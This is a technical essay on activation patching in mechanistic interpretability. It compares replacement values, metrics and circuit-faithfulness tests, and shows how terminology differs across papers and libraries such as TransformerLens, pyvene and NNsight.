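On the greater-than task, changing the metric alone can reverse a head's apparent role. With noise, L6H1 hurts the answer according to the logit difference but helps according to probability and KL divergence. L7H10 and L9H1 appear helpful in all six combinations of baseline and metric, but many other heads appear in only one or two.

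Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, but one of their own results goes against this. In a small model that completes Python documentation, noise corruption produced a long, messy list of heads when they measured the logit difference. When they measured probability, both kinds of corruption produced the same two heads, L3H0 and L3H6, which earlier researchers had found to be directly responsible for the answer.

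### Patched activations outside the normal range

Swapping single entries of an activation vector, like adding noise, can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such swaps do this for almost any shape that the natural activations form. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found measurable shifts away from the natural distribution for three methods used on real models, including the learned subspace swaps described earlier.

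A shift of this kind is harmless for many purposes if nothing downstream responds to it. It can mislead when it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network takes four numbers and classifies an input as A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and otherwise as B. The activations are

class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

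The third hidden unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is zero for all four activations. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, the other two are zero, and the network outputs A. The patch works, but through a unit that no class A input activates. When the same patch is applied to the other class B activation, it works through the first hidden unit, which class A inputs do activate. The network outputs A in both cases, so the two can't be distinguished by the label alone.

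Grant and colleagues suggest checking a patch by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. In this example the effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patches, and the network classifies that point as B, so the patch that worked through a normal unit also fails the check. The example also shows that the network may not classify the average of two class A activations as A, which is a problem for mean ablation.

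For learned subspaces, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. On an artificial task, training with only this penalty reduced the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and swaps still gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. They acknowledge that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that silent units stay silent, and that they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

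### The circuit that scored 87%

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the John and Mary sentences using mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions, and found that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit, changing one choice at a time.

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Using activations from prompts with three unrelated names, instead of their mean, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
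- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of only at those outside the specified set, gave consistently lower scores.

Edge replacement at specific positions comes closest to the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. The median score with this method was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The omitted edges must therefore, on balance, reduce that preference. Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

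Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher for sentences whose opening clause names the repeated person first rather than second.

The order of averaging is another hidden choice. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.7 / 2.05 = 83%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 400%, which average 237.5%.

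A good average can also hide poor results on single prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from prompts where the full model scores the two names almost equally, which makes the denominator close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

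They found similar problems with two other circuits. The circuit for Python documentation did much better when they replaced edges with mean activations than with activations from another prompt. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% when the replacements came from another prompt, and much higher with means.

The sports result is partly due to the baseline. With every activation in the model set to its mean, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. With activations from another prompt, it was 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. An accuracy of 33% therefore means "no information" in the first test but considerable success in the second. The result doesn't refute the proposed circuit, which was meant to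 show where the model recalls the fact and was not claimed to be complete.

### Two correct circuits for one network

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so disagreement between tests might only mean that some of the tests are bad. Miller and colleagues therefore used models compiled with Tracr from known programs. One model outputs, at each position in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

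An attention head in the model's second layer uses an edge from the input only for the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same for every string, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another string doesn't change the output, and the edge is not part of the circuit by that test. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the positions and stops the head from working correctly, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation. The same happens in the toy network when M is 3 on both prompts, where only zero ablation has any effect.

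Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, but tested three search algorithms that use or approximate replacement values from other prompts. None of them fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the replacement value, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The earlier failures were at least partly due to the mismatch between the two definitions of the circuit.

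### Can there be one best practice?

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. If so, the right replacement value depends on the research question. Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean values if they take that decision as given and ask how the model picks the right name.

The choice of prompts also affects the result, since a swap between two prompts tests only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit.

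But some differences between methods come from poor choices rather than different questions. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a circuit described as edges should be tested on edges. L0H10's apparent harm is hard to defend as an answer to any useful question about clean prompts, because the noise had disabled the head's normal behaviour. The floor on probability is also a defect if the aim is to find harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda's advice against noise and probability helps researchers avoid errors like these, but neither it nor any general rule can settle whether finding token positions is part of the task.

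Even where researchers agree on the question, stricter tests may be too hard to satisfy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. The paper defends mean ablation partly on the grounds that it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching, perhaps because patching from a matched prompt leaves more information in place.

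### Repeating the test with other values and other prompts

Some recent studies repeat their main experiments with a different replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zeros in its main experiments and means in a second set. Such checks can confirm a result, as in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how models learn from examples to add one to every sum. When the researchers disabled the heads thought responsible, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy on the task was 0%. This happened whether they used zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt.

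In other studies, the result did not hold when the baseline changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits do better on the band of inputs that the researchers extracted them from. The circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model when the replacement activations came from other prompts. The advantage disappeared with zeros and was no longer significant with means. The paper concludes that the advantage comes from the replacement activations rather than real specialisation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds its circuits using activations from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers switched to means, one circuit for Python documentation in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, but others, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00.

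Results can also vary when the procedure stays fixed and only the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

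They then tested whether a circuit search finds the same circuit when its prompts are resampled. They drew 100 new sets with replacement from each original set of prompts, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all, and ran the search on each new set. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which is equivalent to two circuits of 100 edges each sharing about 72 edges. The average was higher for freshly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). The resampled sets may have scored lower partly because a set drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts.

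Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings. The table shows four of their circuits for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all found with EAP-IG. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The number of shared edges is calculated from the reported circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

| Replacement value | How scores are combined | Edges | Edges shared with the first circuit | Circuit error |
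|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| Corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Mean at each position | Sum | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |

Changing only the replacement value, from the mean to the corrupted prompt's value, gave a smaller version of the same circuit. Also combining the scores by their median gave an almost entirely different circuit with nearly the same error, so a low error doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that fits. On the other two tasks, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them reproduces the behaviour, the small overlap between some of them matters less.

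Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts is above 0.8. Their own average was only 0.561.

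## How broadly is activation patching defined, and how can a reader tell what a paper did?

In the toy network Y = B × M², M and B are both 1 on the corrupted prompt. Replacing M's value with its value from the clean prompt, 3, gives an output of 9. Replacing it with zero gives 0, and adding 2 to M's existing value gives 9 again. Everyone who uses the term "activation patching" would apply it to the first experiment, but only some would apply it to the second, and fewer to the third.

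### A swap, a replacement or any edit

| Change to M | Swaps between inputs only | Any replacement | Any edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in 3, the value from the clean prompt | Patching | Patching | Patching |
| Write in zero or a mean | Not patching | Patching | Patching |
| Add 2 to the current value | Not patching | Not patching | Patching |

Kevin Wang's group used the term in the first sense and Conmy's group in the second. The difference matters most when a paper reports that patching had no effect. If M is 3 on both prompts, swapping in its value from the other prompt does nothing, but setting it to zero does have an effect.

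The widest sense comes from Patchscopes, a framework that Asma Ghandeharioun and others published in 2024. To find out what an activation contains, a researcher copies it from one prompt into an unrelated one, written to make the model put the content into words. There may be no clean and corrupted prompts, and no behaviour to break or restore. The researcher can insert the activation at a different layer or position, or into a different model, and can transform it on the way. Geiger and colleagues consider such transformations closer to activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

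Replacing and steering differ mathematically because a replacement ignores the value the network would have computed, while steering adds to it. In the experiments above, writing in 3 and adding 2 gave the same output on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, where M is already 3, writing in 3 leaves the output at 18, but adding 2 raises it to 2 × 5² = 50.

Geiger and colleagues call replacing an activation with a fixed value a hard intervention. They introduce the term "interventional" for the more general case, where the researcher turns the function that normally computes an activation into a new function. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference, makes nearly the same division. It uses do(v = v′) for patching and zero ablation, and a separate notation for steering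 and scaling, which don't fix v at a particular value.

Some familiar methods fall on an unexpected side of this distinction. Li and Janson's version of noise ablation adds noise to the component's own value, so it belongs with steering, although its name suggests it is similar to zero and mean ablation. A subspace patch can fall on either side, because it sets a few numbers to fixed values in the rotated coordinates, but in the original coordinates each neuron's new value depends partly on its old one. Geiger and colleagues developed interventionals because ordinary hard interventions can't isolate information that several overlapping sets of neurons share.

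### Is patching a kind of ablation, or ablation a kind of patching?

Miller and colleagues treat activation patching as a type of ablation, while Ferrando and colleagues treat zero and mean ablation as types of activation patching. Both umbrella terms cover zeros, means, noised values and values from another prompt, so the two groups differ almost only in what they call the category.

Each choice of term has a drawback. "Ablation" suggests removing something, which fits badly when the researcher writes a clean activation into a corrupted run to restore information. Miller and colleagues have to call this "resample ablating" clean activations. They acknowledge that "patching" usually means changing an activation to some other value and "ablation" usually means deleting it. "Patching" suggests a second run that supplies the patch, but zero ablation has no such run. "Intervention" avoids both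 suggestions, but it also covers steering.

"Ablation" and "interchange intervention" are also arguably worth keeping apart, because they usually test different hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which damage to a brain region shows whether a behaviour depends on that region. They model an ablation study with three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z that is 1 if the researcher has ablated the activation and 0 otherwise. Their diagram is X → Y ← Z, with no arrow from X to Z because the researcher decides whether to ablate.

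No variable in this diagram stands for what the activation represents. An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept but not how it does so. The INFER algorithm from the BERT study does have such a variable, *lexrel*, and predicts a particular label for each value the researcher swaps in.

This distinction doesn't always show up in the forward pass. Geiger and colleagues count resample ablation as a kind of ablation, but it can be the same computation as an interchange intervention. Someone reading only the code would see one activation overwriting another, and would need the paper to learn whether the researchers had predicted a specific output or only looked for damage.

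### Proposals for a common vocabulary

Geiger and his co-authors changed their proposed terminology while revising their theoretical paper. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the paper in January 2023 and the final revision in December 2024. An earlier version, apparently from 2024 since it cites other work from that year, proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The version published in May 2025 uses "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors, and "interchange intervention" for a specific type of intervention on causal models.

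Under the earlier proposal, both groups of researchers would have used the term for the same operation. But the proposal would also have made the term incorrect in many existing papers, which already called ablations "activation patching". The published version accepts the broad usage, so a reader can no longer tell from "we used activation patching" what the replacement value was.

Under the published definitions, an interchange intervention can be performed on a causal model that is not a neural network, so it is not simply a narrower kind of activation patch. Geiger, Richardson and Potts performed one on INFER, an algorithm that has no activations, by setting *lexrel* to its value from another example.

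The two versions also define the indirect effect differently. In the earlier version, it is the output on the new input minus the output on the new input with the mediator set to its old value. In the published version, it is the output on the old input with the mediator set to its new value, minus the output on the old input. If the clean prompt is the new input, the first definition gives the noising effect, which is 18 − 2 = 16 in the toy network, and the second gives the denoising effect, which is 9 − 1 = 8. A reader who quotes the indirect effect from this paper therefore has to check which version she has.

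Mueller and colleagues complain in their survey that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. They sort methods by mediator, which lets a reader compare everything that researchers have tried on, say, attention heads, and makes clear what the basic units of an explanation are. This sorting is less useful for interpreting a single result, because zeroing a head and swapping its output between two prompts involve the same mediator but can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head matters.

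A table in *Position* sorts methods by whether the researcher changes the input, the activations, the representations or the weights. Joshi and colleagues define a representation as the result of applying a map, often a learned one, to an activation. They list activation patching, causal mediation analysis and ablations under activations, and interchange interventions under representations.

The names don't distinguish swapping a raw vector from swapping coordinates that a search found, though the distinction is useful given the dispute over learned directions. The original interchange interventions in the BERT study swapped whole vectors without any map. In their case study of activation patching, Joshi and colleagues themselves write its formula with the symbol for representations. The table only offers examples and may not be meant as a set of definitions. It also lists ROME under weights,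 which is correct for the editing method in the paper by Meng and colleagues. But Miller and colleagues use "ROME" to label the same paper's tracing experiment, which changes no weights.

*Position* mainly proposes that researchers specify the exact quantity they want to know, which statisticians call the estimand. In the toy network, a claim about "the importance of M" might become one about "the average fall in Y when M takes its corrupted value during a clean run". The second phrase specifies the replacement value, the direction and the metric, so a reader could reproduce the experiment from it.

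Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of a claim goes beyond the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Such claims often described a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something or that the researchers had found "the" circuit. The study can't establish whether the papers' authors meant the stronger reading, since such wording may just be a habit of the field.

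Causal terms such as "sufficient" are also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues write that patching identifies a sufficient set of components, but their formula requires only that changing the components shifts the average output. A noising experiment can meet that condition, and Heimersheim and Nanda would say that noising tests whether a component is necessary.

The term "counterfactual" raises a similar difficulty. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder, which ranks evidence from correlations, through the average effects of interventions, to counterfactual claims about what would have happened in one particular case. They put activation patching on the middle rung. But a researcher can rerun the network on one prompt with one chosen replacement value and everything else unchanged, which Vig and colleagues saw as an advantage of studying networks instead of patients. Joshi and colleagues leave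 open when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual.

Even if everyone accepted one definition of "activation patching", the term would specify only one or two of the seven choices in the first section. The list of settings that Miller and colleagues use is awkward in a sentence and omits the corruption of the base run, but it gives a reader more information than any of the proposed names.

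### Separate communities, separate software

The names may have survived partly because different communities used them. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued that the term "mechanistic interpretability" often signals a cultural identity within the AI alignment community, although it also has a narrow technical meaning, the causal analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues, summarising this argument, cite Kevin Wang's circuit study as an example of the cultural use and the studies by Vig, Geiger and Meng as examples of the technical one. "Path patching" comes from the first group of papers, while "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and the use of mediation analysis on language models come from the second. Separate communities can't be the whole explanation, though, since Meng and colleagues cited Vig's study as the model for their method and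 still gave their version a new name.

Software libraries also differ in vocabulary. The most general activation patching function in TransformerLens, generic_activation_patch, takes the tokens of a corrupted prompt and a store of clean activations, so its arguments are named for denoising. A researcher can also use it for noising by swapping the two prompts, but the argument with "clean" in its name then holds corrupted activations.

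Atticus Geiger co-developed pyvene, and the library uses his terms. The inputs are "base" and "sources", and every operation is an "intervention". A plain swap is a VanillaIntervention, and other classes write zeros, add noise or swap rotated coordinates. NNsight, a third library, has no dedicated swap operation. The researcher opens a trace of the forward pass and assigns a new value to the output of a model component. The assignment looks much the same for a swap, a mean or a steering vector, so a reader has to find the earlier line that computed the new value.

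### What each name leaves open

The table gives the most common meaning of each name. "Swap" means writing in the value from another input.

| Name | Who introduced it | Operation | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, for language models, following Pearl | Measures total, direct and indirect effects | The replacement value, and which "natural indirect effect" |
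| Interchange intervention | Geiger, Richardson and Potts | Swap | How the researchers paired the inputs, and whether they scored an effect size or a match with an algorithm |
| Activation patching | Unclear; Wang and colleagues were early users | Usually a swap | The replacement value, the direction and the receivers |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues | Adds noise to the input, then restores clean activations | Whether a later paper uses noise, restoration or neither |
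| Zero and mean ablation | No single group | Writes in zeros or an average | The inputs behind the average |
| Resample ablation | Redwood Research | Swap with a randomly drawn input | Whether the draw was random, and what the two inputs share |
| Causal scrubbing | Redwood Research | Makes every swap that a hypothesis says is harmless | The hypothesis, and how many separate inputs the researchers drew |
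| Knockout | Wang and colleagues, for circuits | Mean ablation of heads outside the circuit | The replacement value in other papers |
| Path patching | Wang and colleagues; Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it | Swap that reaches one receiver, or follows complete paths | Where the path ends, and which components stay frozen |
| Edge patching | Conmy and colleagues automated it as "activation patching" | Swap along one connection | Which components count as nodes, and the state of the other edges |
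| Attention knockout | Geva and colleagues | Blocks attention between two positions | The range of layers |
| Subspace patching, or distributed interchange intervention | Makelov, Lange and Nanda; Geiger and others | Swap along chosen directions | How the researchers found the directions |
| Attribution patching | Nanda | Estimates the effect of a swap from gradients | Which run supplied the gradient, and whether anyone checked the estimate |

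### Decoding three papers

To work out what a paper did, a reader can try to complete this sentence from its methods section:

While the model processed *this input*, the researchers replaced *this activation* at *these positions* with *this value*, let *these components* receive the change, and measured *this quantity*.

If one of the six items is missing from the main text, it may be in the appendix or the code. For attribution patching, the sentence describes only what the researchers were trying to estimate.

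The three papers below call their methods causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and activation patching. In their comparison of earlier work, Miller and colleagues list all three as using activations from another run.

| Item | Vig and colleagues, neurons | Meng and colleagues, single states | Conmy and colleagues, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "The nurse said that" | A factual prompt with noise on its subject | A clean prompt |
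| Activation | One neuron | The residual stream after one layer | The output that one edge carries |
| Positions | The profession word | Each token in turn | All tokens |
| Value | From "The man said that" | From the same prompt without noise | From a corrupted prompt |
| Components that receive the change | Everything downstream | Everything downstream | One receiver |
| Quantity | Proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she" | Rise in the probability of the right answer | Rise in KL divergence from the full model |

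A reader can also use the completed sentences to check a summary. Miller and colleagues, summarizing Vig and colleagues, give "all tokens" as the positions. That may describe the attention experiments, but the neuron experiments changed only the profession word. Miller and colleagues also list heads as nodes, which they define as replacing a component's output, but Vig and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights and let the output recompute. Finally, they describe the source activation as clean, which makes "man" the clean prompt, although the stereotype appears on "nurse". Writing down the actual sentences instead of labeling one "clean" avoids this confusion.

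The entry under positions is "specific tokens" for both Meng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, but the two studies used positions differently. Wang and colleagues chose positions in advance to state a hypothesis, because their circuit assigned a role to each. Meng and colleagues were looking for a hypothesis, so they restored one position at a time across the whole prompt to see which ones mattered. Their entry for granularity, "layers", fits the restored states but leaves out that the separate results for MLP and attention blocks come from restoring ten blocks at once.

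Miller and colleagues also use two labels for writing clean activations into a corrupted run. They call it "restore clean" in their list of options but "resample clean" in their comparison of earlier work. A reader could easily think the second label describes the replacement value, when it refers to the direction of the experiment.

It is harder to tell what Conmy and colleagues' paper did because the edges that ACDC has already removed stay corrupted in the base run. Suppose ACDC tests the edge from M to the output in the toy network, and we measure the fall in the output instead of KL divergence. If the edge from B is still in place, the output falls from 18 to 2, a drop of 16. If ACDC has already removed the edge from B, the output falls from 9 to 1, a drop of 8. The second drop equals the denoising effect, although Miller and colleagues correctly classify ACDC as damaging a clean run.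 To reproduce one edge's score, a reader therefore needs to know which edges ACDC had removed before testing it.

One completed sentence may not cover a whole paper. For example, the value in the table doesn't apply to Conmy and colleagues' use of zero ablation on Tracr models.

The choice of receiving components affects what a researcher can conclude from a good score. When a researcher restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, as Meng and colleagues did, every later component can respond to it. Miller and colleagues point out that clean information can then reach the output through connections outside the proposed circuit. If the researcher instead corrupts every edge outside the circuit during a clean run, clean information can reach the output only through the circuit's edges. A recovered answer in the first experiment shows that the activation was enough when the rest of the network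 could respond to it, while a preserved answer in the second shows that the circuit was enough when all other edges carried corrupted values.
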